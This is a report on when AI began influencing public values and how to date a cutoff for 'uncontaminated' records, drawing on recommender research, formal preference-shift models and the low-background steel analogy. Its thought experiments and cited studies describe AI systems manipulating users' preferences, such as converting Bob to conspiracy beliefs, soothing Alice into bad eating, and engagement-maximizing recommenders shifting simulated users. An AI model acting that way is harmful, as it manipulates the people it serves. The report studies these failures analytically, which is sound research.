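# Where to Date the Start of AI Influence on Public Values

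## Why anyone would want a record of values from before AI

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act on what people want or value. Much of it treats those values as already fixed, so that a system can learn and then serve them. But people's values change, and AI systems are now one of the things that change them. One response is to have AI serve human values as they were before AI began to shape them, which requires choosing a date for when that influence began.

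In this report, public values are what a population holds to be good, right or important, as far as surveys or texts record it. A snapshot is a record of those values, or of human writing, that ends at a particular date. The cutoff date is the date after which a record no longer counts as free of AI influence. Candidate dates range from 2004, when Google began autocompleting search queries, to the late 2020s.

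*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 alignment papers, found that most never define "values" and use "preferences" as a stand-in, which risks reducing complex ideas to a choice between two options. Someone's preference between two answers on a screen can change in an afternoon, while a view on divorce or on children's duties to their parents probably changes over years, so AI could have begun to influence the two at quite different times.

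### A target that moves

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to keep her off unhealthy food, whatever she says later. If the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about health than by nagging her, leaving her content but eating badly. She would then say the assistant had served her well, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and presents a mathematical framework in which a person's scoring of outcomes can change, including through the AI's own actions.

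Carroll and colleagues give a second, numerical example, in which Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one the system shows him scores minus 100 by his present standards, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at plus 100. The total is positive by the third step, so a system that scores every moment by what Bob wants at that moment will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems which learn by trial and error from clicks come close to this scoring rule in practice, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

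The obvious fix is to score everything by Bob's starting values, which serve as a small-scale pre-AI baseline. If Bob doesn't yet believe in conspiracies when his values are recorded, this works, because the best policy is to leave him alone. If he already believes in them, the same rule has the system show him conspiracies permanently. Whether the fix works therefore depends on when his values were recorded, and the formal structure of the problem doesn't determine the right time. Even with a well-timed record, a therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial outlook may encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would have come to question.

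Bob is one person. For a whole population, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat those beliefs back with added authority, and then learn them again from people who now hold them more firmly. In their model, one AI adviser and a number of users all try to estimate some quantity. Each user treats the adviser's answer as independent evidence, though it already contains the user's own opinion, and so counts that opinion twice. With N agents in total, and with λ₁ for the adviser's trust in each user and λ₂ for each user's trust in the adviser, the group is certain to miss the truth if

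(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users and one adviser, it is enough for both trust levels to exceed 0.1. The result is less alarming than it looks, because the model's users never talk to one another and people tend to give each member's view less weight as a group grows. It also concerns a quantity with a correct answer, and many questions of value may not have one. Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real conversations with GPT models. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in users' messages after new versions came out, though in some cases diversity rose over time. This evidence is only suggestive, but if anything like this loop exists, a developer who keeps collecting new data on what people value will partly be collecting the output of earlier models.

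### Four answers, none of them clean

One answer is that AI should take great care not to affect human values at all. This rules out crude influence, such as terrifying people into agreement or addicting them to something. But upbringing, schooling and the surrounding culture always shape what people value, and there is no neutral way to raise a child that would reveal what values look like without any influence. An AI that does anything significant will shape values too, and telling it to leave them alone does not specify which of its many possible side effects are allowed.

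Another approach is to ask what people would value if AI were not affecting them. In principle this is the right comparison, and the formal definition of influence rests on it, but these hypothetical people cannot be surveyed. Anyone making the comparison also has to specify why the imagined world lacks AI. If humanity had banned the technology, people there would presumably be more cautious than real people, and their values would differ for that reason too.

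The third answer is to use the values people hold just before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, instead of the values of an imaginary world. These people are real and will leave an enormous documentary record, but they will have little or no experience of what comes afterwards. Their views on uploading minds to computers or redesigning human genes will be naive, and the gap between their experience and later life will widen every year.

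One could also average human values over a period of time. That only slows the problem, because a system that influences values for long enough can still move the average.

Carroll and colleagues reached a similar impasse in a formal analysis. They compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. A separate dispute is whether it is wise to hold an AI to the values of one period. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) warns that fixed values can lock in a mistaken morality, while values left free to evolve can drift until nobody today would recognize them as moral.

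Only the third answer requires a calendar date, and that date is the late 2020s rather than 2022, chosen to come before superintelligence. By then AI will already have influenced people's values, since they will have lived for years with chatbots and for longer with earlier systems. Someone who wants a record of values from before any AI influence needs an earlier cutoff, and has to decide which of those systems count.

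### What the four technologies do

A ranked feed selects existing posts or videos and orders them by a learned prediction of what will hold the user's attention. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the software first cuts the pool of possible posts to a few hundred. It then estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or keep watching each one, sorts them by that estimate, and makes some adjustments so that a single poster does not fill the screen. These estimates rest mainly on how similar users responded to similar posts. They are poor guesses about an individual, since on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts. They are much better in the aggregate, which is where any effect on public values would have to appear.

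Most commercial machine translation systems once relied on rules that linguists wrote by hand. *Statistical machine translation live* (Och, 2006) announced Google's alternative, which learned from billions of words, including texts paired with their human translations. That system translated words and phrases more or less separately. Ten years later, Google moved to a neural network that reads the entire sentence before producing a translation word by word. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) reported that the network cut errors by more than 55% to 85% on several major language pairs, though it could still drop words or mangle names. Translation systems add new wording for opinions that somebody else already held.

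Predictive text is software that proposes the next words while a person writes. The simplest kind completes a search query, as Google Suggest did from December 2004. Gmail's Smart Reply, described in Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), offered a few short ready-made answers to a message. Smart Compose, introduced in Wu's *Smart Compose* (2018), went further and finished the user's sentences. It uses the words typed so far, the subject line, the previous email and the date, so it can propose "Happy new year" in the right month. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explains that the software builds several candidate phrases word by word and shows only the most probable one, and only if its score passes a confidence threshold. By 2019 the feature was saving users more than a billion characters of typing a week.

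A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It generates text by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the input. Developers of chatbots then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers. Feeds adapt to each user separately, and researchers have suspected them of driving people apart. Qiu and colleagues point out that developers mostly fit a language model to all its users at once, so its influence is more likely to show up as a population drawing together.

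These categories overlap. Smart Compose is a language model with a narrow job, and the first Google Translate was partly one too. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) notes that the 2006 system depended on language models that captured how often words and short phrases occur. A cutoff at the first widely used language model would therefore fall in 2006 or earlier, long before most people had heard the term.

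### The candidate dates

| Year | System | How it could reach values |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Search autocomplete (Google Suggest) | Steers people towards some questions and shows them what others ask |
| 2006 | Statistical machine translation (Google Translate) | Supplies the words in which readers meet foreign news and opinion |
| 2009 to 2018 | Ranked feeds (Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, TikTok) | Select which posts people see, and so which opinions look common |
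| 2015 to 2018 | Predictive text in email (Smart Reply, Smart Compose) | Proposes phrases that people send as their own |
| 2016 | Neural machine translation | As in 2006, with smoother text that is harder to recognize as a machine's |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Generates whole passages, which reach readers mostly through other companies' products |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Answers the public's questions directly, moral and political ones included |
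| Late 2020s | The last systems before superintelligence | All of the above, perhaps with far greater powers of persuasion |

The third column lists possible routes of influence, whether or not they affected anyone's values. Ranked feeds have a range of years because it is hard to choose a single date. The platforms changed over at different times, and Facebook's 2010 formula used weights that engineers had set by hand, without machine learning.

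Most of the years are also release dates, which are a poor guide to how many people a system reaches. Google Translate's statistical system began with only Arabic and English, and a cutoff at 2006 would guard against it when hardly anyone had used it. Le and Schuster reported that Google was producing about 18 million translations a day from Chinese to English in September 2016. According to Yao, people were translating around a trillion words a month with Google's various tools by April 2026.

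### Archives and surveys

A cutoff date applies to a record of values, and the two main kinds are text archives and surveys. Archives hold books, newspapers, forum posts and web pages, which people wrote for their own purposes, so a reader has to infer the values from them. In a survey, researchers ask a sample of a population fixed questions and count the answers.

AI can affect an archive by writing some of the text or by changing the minds of the people who write it. The popular comparison with steel made before the first atomic tests fits AI-written text much better than it fits human writing shaped by AI. Surveys are mostly exposed only to AI's influence on people's views, except when respondents let a chatbot fill in the form.

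The same technology can matter a great deal for a record of human wording and hardly at all for a record of uninfluenced opinion, or the reverse. Machine translation can fill the web with sentences no human wrote without much changing its readers' values. Ranked feeds can change what people think while leaving them to write their own words. A forum post from 2017 may be entirely human-written but still not record uninfluenced opinion, because its author had spent years reading what a feed put at the top. Smart Compose matters less to a public archive than its billion characters a week might suggest, since most email stays private.

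Archives and surveys also have different weaknesses. An archive over-represents people who publish, for most of history a small and educated minority, but later readers can use it to study questions its writers never thought of. A survey can reach people who never publish, but it holds answers only to the questions on the form, and nobody can go back to 2005 to ask one that the researchers left out.

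## Deciding what the date is meant to mark

No one can say when AI influence began without first choosing a measure, a threshold and a population. The measure might be support for a policy in a survey, or how often a word appears in newspapers. The threshold is how large the effect must be to count as a beginning, which could be one changed mind or a million. The choice of population can matter just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot reaches 40 million of a country's 50 million people and raises support for some view among them by 5 percentage points. National support then rises by 4 points, but support across a world of 8 billion people rises by only 0.025 points. With a threshold of one point, AI influence has begun in that country but not in the world as a whole.

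### Four possible starting points

A system's first deployment is the easiest event to date, because companies announce it. A system can hardly influence the public before its release, so a record that ends before then should be free of that system's influence. But we can't infer from the launch date whether the system later had an effect, or how large it was.

Mass exposure begins when a stated share of the population uses the system or encounters its output. A company's user count leaves out people who only encounter the output, such as someone who reads machine-translated news every week but has never opened a translation tool. The choice of share can also move the date by years, because a system may take that long to get from 10% of adults to 50%.

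The first trace in text or speech is when AI first visibly changes how people write or talk. Researchers look for marker words that language models overuse, such as "delve". A trace can appear before mass exposure if the few people who use the system write much of what gets published. A writer can also leave a trace without changing their opinion, for example by accepting a suggested word.

The first shift in attitudes matters most for a record of values, but it is also the hardest event to date. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas over three rounds, and to fill in a questionnaire about their own value priorities in each round. In the second round, participants either discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, or read a fixed set of considerations that the same models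 had generated. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. Even so, the people who chatted came to put more weight on personal concerns, such as their own advancement, relative to concerns about others. They differed from the readers by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference had shrunk almost to zero.

Whether AI shifted these people's values therefore depends on when they filled in the questionnaire, so a date based on attitudes needs to specify how long a shift must last. Some effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks. Even a brief effect might matter for people who consult a chatbot every day, if each conversation renews it before it fades, but an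 experiment with a single conversation can't show whether this happens.

The comparison group in Rahman's experiment also read AI-generated text, so the result estimates what conversation adds to reading, not the difference between AI and no AI. Any claim about influence depends on a comparison like this, which the formal definition makes explicit.

### Influence compared with what

A standard model of an AI system's decisions has a single reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state the person might be in. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Bob was in one state before he came to believe in conspiracy theories and in another afterwards. A transition rule gives the probabilities of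 how the world and the person's cognitive state will change, given the present situation and the AI's action.

The next ingredient is an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The person's cognitive state still changes, because people grow older, meet others and read books. Natural evolution is the probability distribution over the sequences of states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on that the person would go through under inaction. It is a distribution rather than a single path because chance plays a part in anyone's life. An AI policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

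P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction).

Any departure from the values a person would have held without AI counts as influence, whatever its size or direction and whether or not it is good for the person. This includes cases where AI keeps somebody from changing her mind when she otherwise would have. Opinion could therefore stay flat in surveys for ten years even if AI's influence was strong.

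The definition depends on what counts as inaction. For one person's assistant, inaction could mean switching it off. For a ranked feed it is less obvious, because users would see something else in its place. Researchers have compared feeds with posts in reverse chronological order, random posts, other ranking systems and no platform at all, and Carroll and colleagues note that the right baseline is in dispute. For AI as a whole, the comparison is with a society that never had it.

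### From influence to onset

By itself, this definition gives a useless date. It counts any influence, however small, so a single user whose opinion changed slightly because of a suggested search would be enough to put the start at the first deployment or soon after. A usable definition has to include the size of the departure.

Carroll and colleagues write about one person, though they suggest that the same model could describe the combined preferences of a group. Let V(t) be the values of a population at time t, on some stated measure, and let N(t) be what that measure would show under natural evolution. Choose a distance d between the two and a threshold ε. Then

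onset = the earliest t at which d(V(t), N(t)) ≥ ε.

The distance and the threshold are this report's own addition, and other choices are possible.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) contains the closest published proposal, a limit on AI systems. It compares a person's expected preferences under an AI policy with those under a baseline policy, and caps both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over time. The paper leaves open how to measure the gap, which baseline to use and how large the caps should be. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor, for example, the paper suggests a comparison with a human tutor.

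A cap on the sum of the yearly gaps would give a different date from a cap on the gap itself. Suppose AI holds a population 0.2 points away from its natural course for ten years. The gap never reaches one point, but the running total reaches one point after five years and two after ten. The running total suits someone who worries about long exposure to a small bias. For a snapshot, the gap on the day of the survey matters more, because it is the error in the record.

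Another difficulty is that Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between averages, which can be zero even when many people have changed their minds. If a feed raises support for a policy from 50% to 60% in one half of the population and lowers it to 40% in the other half, the average stays at 50%. Feeds may push people's views further apart, so a date for them should rest on a distance that compares groups or whole distributions. An average is more suitable for language models if they make people's views more alike.

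Dating the start of AI influence requires a comparison with a world in which the AI never acted, because comparing each year only with the year before can miss a slow change in values. A system that moves opinion by half a point a year would never pass a one-point threshold in a year-by-year comparison, though after twenty years it would have moved opinion by ten points. Research on AI side effects uses a similar comparison, the "stepwise inaction" baseline, which is a world where the AI skipped only its latest action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use it for good reasons in training simulated robots, but they warn that a simple comparison of this kind misses delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks later, the broken vase has by then become part of the baseline.

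### What a snapshot leaves out

A snapshot of values stays fixed while values continue to evolve naturally. Of the definitions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare, it most resembles "initial reward", which scores everything by a person's starting values and could keep Bob believing in conspiracies. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows a different failure. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he has never pursued it. An AI that serves his initial values encourages him, he becomes a poet, and he finds that he hates the life. The AI keeps encouraging him because it still scores outcomes by his initial values. Fixing the values used for scoring did not stop the AI from changing him.

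Krakovna and colleagues found a related fault in simulated robots that are penalised for any difference from the starting state. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The robot can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but it takes the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would count as an irreversible change. An AI that measured its effects on society against a 2019 survey could make the same mistake. It would treat ordinary changes in opinion from one generation to the next as damage, and would have a reason to prevent them.

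The obvious fix is "natural shifts", in which the AI scores each step by the cognitive states the person might have been in at that moment without AI, weighted by probability. The standard then moves with the person's own development. Carroll and colleagues find two problems with this. It forgoes any improvement beyond what would have happened anyway, which is a strange restriction for a tutor or a therapist. It also fails to prevent influence. Without AI, Derek never tries poetry and so never loses his ambition to be a poet. His natural values therefore still favour a poet's life, and the AI still pushes him into it.

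Populations also pose a practical problem, because no archive records the values people would have had without AI influence. This doesn't matter much before the onset, because real and natural values by definition differ by less than the threshold, so an ordinary survey measures both reasonably well. After the onset, researchers have to estimate the natural values.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) attempts such an estimate for recommender systems, the software behind ranked feeds and similar products. The ideal comparison would be between a recommender's users and people who could see and weigh all the content there is. Such people don't exist, so the paper uses a recommender that shows random items as a stand-in for having no recommender. For the items that users choose under the real system, the distance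 is the difference between how much users value them with their current preferences and how much they would have valued them with the preferences they would have developed under the random one.

In a simulation, a recommender that learned to maximize long-run engagement moved its users' preferences towards a single region of the possible range. Under a random recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way. The engagement-maximizing system's items scored a total of 7.49 by its users' new preferences. The same items would have scored minus 0.08 by the users' initial preferences and minus 1.09 by the preferences they would have developed naturally. The difference was therefore about 7.6 from initial preferences and 8.6 from natural ones. Comparing with initial preferences understated the influence because these users would have moved the other way if left alone.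 The same comparison would have overstated it if they had been drifting in the recommender's direction anyway.

The users were simulated, in a setting the researchers built to reward manipulation. A random feed would also shape people's preferences. So would watching television or talking to neighbours, which people might do without any recommender.

### Why surveys give a late date

Whether a survey can detect an influence depends partly on how large the influence is. In an example with invented numbers, half of a population supports some policy. A new system reaches 10% of people and raises support among them by 2 percentage points, while support among everyone else stays the same. Support in the whole population then rises by 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 percentage points, from 50% to 50.2%.

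Researchers survey one random sample before the system arrives and another afterwards. They use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means that they would wrongly report a change one time in twenty if nothing had happened. They also want 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real change of this size four times in five. With support near 50%, the number of respondents they need in each wave is about

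n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / δ² = 3.92 / δ²,

where δ is the change as a proportion. For 0.2 points δ is 0.002, and each wave needs about 980,000 respondents. Opinion surveys usually question a few thousand people at most. If the system instead reaches 80% of people and moves them by 5 points, support rises by 4 points and about 2,450 respondents per wave are enough. The shift is twenty times larger, so the sample can be four hundred times smaller.

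Suppose the system reaches another 10% of the population every year and raises support in each new group by 5 points. Overall support then rises by half a point a year, so it crosses a one-point threshold for onset after two years. A survey with 2,450 respondents per wave would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the change at that stage. That chance would not reach 80% until the eighth year, six years after the onset.

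Researchers can shorten the delay by combining many survey waves, following the same people over time or looking only at groups that took up the system early. But the example also assumes that nothing else was changing, which makes AI's effect easier to detect. If support had already been rising by half a point a year for other reasons, it would have risen by 8 points after eight years, and researchers could not tell from the two samples alone that AI had caused half of the rise. The problem is worse if AI slows or reverses an existing trend, since the total change may then be close to zero.

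Surveys tend to date the onset late. Failing to find a shift is weak evidence that none took place, especially in a system's first years. A detected shift that researchers can trace to AI still sets the latest possible date for the onset, and deployment sets the earliest. For a system that spreads slowly, these dates could be a decade apart.

### Which influences should count

The date also depends on whether an influence must be intended. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that an AI system uses "purposefully", and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses what that word could mean for a machine. In its reading, a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This is meant to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI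 Systems* (2023) lists intent as one of four aspects of manipulation, alongside incentives, covertness and harm.

If influence had to be intentional to count, machine translation and Smart Compose would probably not qualify, since neither plans around its effect on anyone's opinions. Most ranked feeds might not qualify either. According to a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, most recommenders in use optimized only immediate engagement, though YouTube had explored planning over longer periods by 2019. A start date based on feeds would then move from around 2010 to 2019 at the earliest, and perhaps to the arrival of chatbots.

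The 2024 definition is meant to include accidental influence. Its extreme case is a system rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible. If that behaviour changes how a person's values develop, the system has influenced those values, even though its reward has nothing to do with them. This is the better rule for a record of values, because an accidental shift distorts the record as much as a deliberate one.

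It is harder to decide whether the influence must come from a system that learned from data. Requiring this would exclude rule-based translation programs and Facebook's hand-weighted feed of 2010, but keep Google Translate's 2006 system. Without the requirement, the date moves back, and it is hard to say where it should stop, since newspaper editors were choosing what the public read long before computers did. The drawback of the requirement is that whatever doesn't count as AI becomes part of natural evolution, so any opinions shaped by Facebook's formula would count as people's natural opinions. Some line of this kind is still necessary if the date is to mark the start of AI influence rather than of mass media.

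Finally, one could count only illegitimate influence. A woman reads machine-translated newspapers from both sides of a foreign war and changes her mind about it. A lonely man's feed shows him increasingly angry videos until he joins an extremist group. AI played a part in both changes, but few people would object to the first. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that the distinction is real, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor hinder legitimate ones. If only illegitimate changes counted, machine translation might have no onset, and the onset for feeds would come later than the first measurable shift in values.

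Legitimacy would also be very hard to measure, because it depends on how somebody came to change her mind, and a survey records only her answer. A formal model doesn't settle whether influence is legitimate either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is too tired to exercise and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her, but who welcomes the nudges once they have given her energy. Her case is mathematically identical to that of Bob and the conspiracy theories, with the same actions, scores and transitions, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob.

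A cutoff date should count legitimate influence as well as illegitimate influence, even though this makes the date earlier. People who use the record can still accept later changes in values that they judge legitimate, but they would find it much harder to remove illegitimate influence from a record that ended too late.

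## Low-background steel and the idea of uncontaminated text

People who collect writing from before ChatGPT often compare it to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Some laboratories use this steel because it is less radioactive than later metal. The comparison makes it seem easier than it is to pick a cutoff year and trust everything older. The history of the steel is more complicated than a single break in 1945, and text differs from steel in ways that affect the date.

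### How steel becomes radioactive

Steelmaking uses a lot of air. A blast furnace smelts iron ore with a stream of hot air, and in the Bessemer process, the usual way to make steel until the mid-twentieth century, steelmakers then blew more air through the molten iron. After 1945 that air carried radionuclides, unstable atoms that give off radiation as they decay. The most common one in contaminated steel is cobalt-60. Cobalt bonds and melts so much like iron that it stays in the metal, while caesium-137 ends up in the dust and radium-226 in the slag, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *60Co Contamination in Iron and Steel* (2013), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security.

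It is unclear how much of this contamination continued after steelmakers replaced the Bessemer process with one that uses pure oxygen. Sandia says pure oxygen keeps atmospheric cobalt out at that stage. Others point out that the oxygen also comes from the atmosphere.

Sandia National Laboratories describes four ways that steel becomes contaminated, and fallout is no longer a significant one. From the 1950s, steelworks put pellets of cobalt-60 in the brick linings of blast furnaces to monitor wear. As the bricks eroded, the pellets dropped into the molten iron, and a detector outside registered the fall in radiation. Neutrons can also turn the ordinary cobalt in some steels into cobalt-60. But most contamination now comes from scrap, which sometimes contains lost medical or industrial radiation sources. In 1983 the Auburn Steel Company in New York State accidentally melted one and contaminated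 more than 100 tons of steel. The cleanup closed the plant for 28 days and cost over $2 million.

Recycling then spread traces of cobalt-60 through most of the world's steel. So even for steel, the start date depends on how the contamination arrived: 1945 for fallout, the 1950s for furnace pellets, and some later year for when recycling had spread the cobalt that widely.

### How large the fallout was

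Accounts of low-background steel often quote three figures for the average person's yearly radiation dose: 2.40 millisieverts (a unit of dose that allows for biological harm) from natural sources, 0.11 from fallout at its peak in 1963, and 0.005 from fallout by 2008. *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2010), from UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that reviews radiation levels, gives the same numbers. Fallout therefore added less than 5% to the natural dose at its peak and about 0.2% by 2008. The peak figure is an estimate, and the International Radiation Protection Association has put it at 0.15 millisieverts.

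Countries carried out 502 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980, most intensively in 1952–1958 and 1961–1962. The radiation dose began to fall after the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

These figures measure doses to people, so they are only a rough guide to what was in the steel. Most of the remaining dose comes from carbon-14, which decays over thousands of years. But cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.3 years, so steel that absorbed some in 1963 now has about one part in 3,800 of it left.

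The old steel mattered for instruments that measure very faint radiation. *A Historically Significant Shield for In Vivo Measurements* (Lynch, 2007) describes rooms where technicians measure the radioactivity inside a person's body, which radiation from ordinary steel walls could obscure. One source of metal was the battleship USS Indiana, built around 1940. The US Navy cut six eight-inch plates from its gun turret in 1964, and a veterans' hospital near Chicago built them into an iron room, according to VA's *The battleship in Building One*. In a 1966 press release, the hospital said a chief reason for using the plates was that they were free of fallout.

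### From steel to text

Pant (2025), in *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel*, traces the comparison between low-background steel and text to a post by the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. McDonald likened steel for sensitive detectors to data from before 2022, which future AI systems might need. Several writers made the same comparison in 2023. They worried mostly that training language models on the output of earlier models might cause errors to build up and unusual cases to disappear.

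In March 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming set up a website called Low-background Steel to point people to collections from before AI-generated text was widespread. He announced it more widely in a blog post on 10 June 2025. One of them, GitHub's Arctic Code Vault, holds public software as it stood in February 2020, while the site's copy of Wikipedia dates from August 2022. Only the first predates GPT-3, so the site would need to drop its Wikipedia copy if GPT-3 set the cutoff.

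Maurice Chiodo, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, drew a sharper line at 2022. Landymore's *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet* quotes him as saying that data collected before then has "minimal, if any, contamination from generative AI". This is a reasonable claim about who or what wrote the text, but it doesn't cover machine translation or ranked feeds. Chiodo was concerned with model training and competition rather than values, since companies that gathered clean data early could have an advantage over later rivals.

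Chiodo also said the German admiral who sank his own fleet at Scapa Flow in 1919 had provided an "almost infinite supply" of clean steel. That story is probably exaggerated, according to a column in Connect Savannah. Salvagers had raised most of the ships by the end of the 1930s, and scrapped American warships provided plenty of old steel. The Indiana alone supplied 65 tons of armour to the Illinois hospital and 210 tons to a medical centre in Utah.

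### A dataset that stopped in 2021

Robyn Speer's wordfreq, a free software library, estimates how often people use each word in more than 40 languages. Speer has stopped updating it, leaving a snapshot of language up to about 2021. *Why wordfreq will not be updated* gives three reasons, including that text from language models had filled the open web, one of the library's main sources, and distorted the counts. Speer's example is "delve", which ChatGPT uses so often that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold, according to the researcher Philip Shapira.

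The other two reasons have nothing to do with contamination. Twitter and Reddit had stopped giving away their data. Speer also no longer wanted to collect text in bulk, because people had come to associate this with companies that train AI on other people's writing. Speer might therefore have ended wordfreq even if the web had stayed clean, which weakens its 2021 end date as evidence for a cutoff.

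Not all of the data in Speer's *wordfreq* runs to 2021. Its documentation lists book data from 2012, a news collection from 2014 and film subtitles from 2018. To limit the effect of any one unusual source, the library drops the highest and lowest frequency for each word and averages the rest. This would have protected the averages if AI text had filled only one source, but not if the same words had become more common on the web, Reddit and Twitter at the same time.

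The example of "delve" can be put into a formula. Let h be how often people use a word, m how often language models use it, and s the share of the archive that models wrote. The frequency in the archive as a whole is

f = (1 − s) × h + s × m.

If models wrote a tenth of the archive and people's use of "delve" hadn't changed, models would have to use the word 91 times as often as people for its overall frequency, f, to be ten times the earlier human rate, h. If people had also started to use it more, a lower multiple would be enough. The total isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, though only the second involves any influence on people.

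### Measuring steel, inferring authorship

A laboratory can measure a piece of steel's radioactivity with a detector, without relying on claims about when the steel was made. The measurement is less useful for finding out where the radioactivity came from. *Cosmogenic activation in double beta decay experiments* (2020) describes a test in which researchers left stainless steel outdoors for 314 days to see which radionuclides cosmic rays would produce in it. They could not measure how much cobalt-60 the rays had produced because the steel already contained cobalt-60 from human sources.

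Whether text is contaminated depends only on its origin. Unlike radioactivity in steel, origin cannot be measured in a sentence, because a person and a machine can write the same words. Marker words can suggest that models wrote some share of a large collection, but they are poor evidence about a single page, so collectors rely on the date of a text.

A file's date can be proved, at least from now on, with the cryptographic time-stamps that *Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure* recommends. These let anyone check that the file existed before a certain moment without having to trust its owner. But a time-stamp shows only that the file is old. To conclude that a person wrote it, one must also assume that no machine could have written it at the time. That assumption is safe for a reflective essay from 2010, but not for a web page that somebody ran through a translation program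 in 2008, or for a company earnings report from 2015, when, as Pant notes, the Associated Press was already publishing automated ones.

Even a perfect test of authorship would not detect the influence of ranked feeds on human writers, who pick up ideas from those feeds much as steel picks up radioactive contamination from the air used in the furnace.

### How clean is clean enough

Physicists' standard for clean steel depends on the instrument. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Low Background Stainless Steel for the Pressure Vessel*, needed a container for PandaX-II, a detector in China that searches for dark matter. They used a simulation to work out how radioactive the container's steel could be without causing more false signals than the experiment could tolerate. Their steel had about 1 millibecquerel of cobalt-60 per kilogram, or about one decay every 17 minutes in each kilogram.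 *The GERDA experiment for the search of 0νββ decay in 76Ge* (2012) reports that another experiment, which looks for a rare decay in germanium, used steel that averaged 19 millibecquerels per kilogram, with a copper shield between the steel and the detectors. Some planned experiments are so sensitive that *Ultra-pure nickel for structural components of low-radioactivity instruments* (2026) examines nickel as a structural material instead.

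The same reasoning applies to text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models wrote 2% of an archive. If people use a rare word 5 times per million words and models use it 500 times, the word's frequency in the archive is 14.9 per million, about three times the human rate. The archive is therefore useless for studying that word. But if 50% of the human posts and 70% of the machine posts favour a policy, the archive puts support at 50.4%. A researcher who can accept an error of one percentage point could still use it to study opinion, until models had written more than 5% of it.

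Evidence is mixed on how much AI text can go into a new model's training data without making the model worse. Pant describes experiments by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained repeatedly on generated text got worse, even when a tenth of the original data stayed in the mixture. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models got worse when each new batch of generated text replaced the last, but not when all the original data was kept and each batch was added to it. A developer could reasonably train a model on a mixture that would be too contaminated to use as a record of values.

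This makes "before any AI text" a poor general rule for a cutoff. Someone who knows the likely size of the error and can tolerate it may accept a later archive. But the error depends on m, the views that models express, as well as on how much they wrote. If machine posts agreed with human posts on a question, even a large share of them would not change the estimate.

### Supplies of new material

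The dose from fallout peaked 18 years after the first test and then fell for decades. A similar peak for AI text would require people to stop publishing it, and nothing comparable to the 1963 treaty is in force. AI text also doesn't decay, and a web page generated in 2023 may have passed through several generations of models by 2080. In this respect AI text is more like scrap metal, where each round of recycling mixes old contamination into new metal.

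Steelmakers can still produce clean metal, so physicists don't depend on shipwrecks. Zhang and colleagues tested eight samples of commercial stainless steel and found between 6 and 75 millibecquerels of cobalt-60 per kilogram. They then tested two steels made without scrap. A research institute made one for them from pure iron and refined metals, and a commercial mill had made the other from fresh ore for use in nuclear reactors. Both had about 1 millibecquerel per kilogram, even though the mill reused its crucible many times and stored its alloy metals outdoors. Avoiding scrap therefore probably mattered much more than avoiding modern air. Such steel can also be made in large quantities. *The Detector System of The Daya Bay Reactor Neutrino Experiment* (2015) describes a single order of 260 tons.

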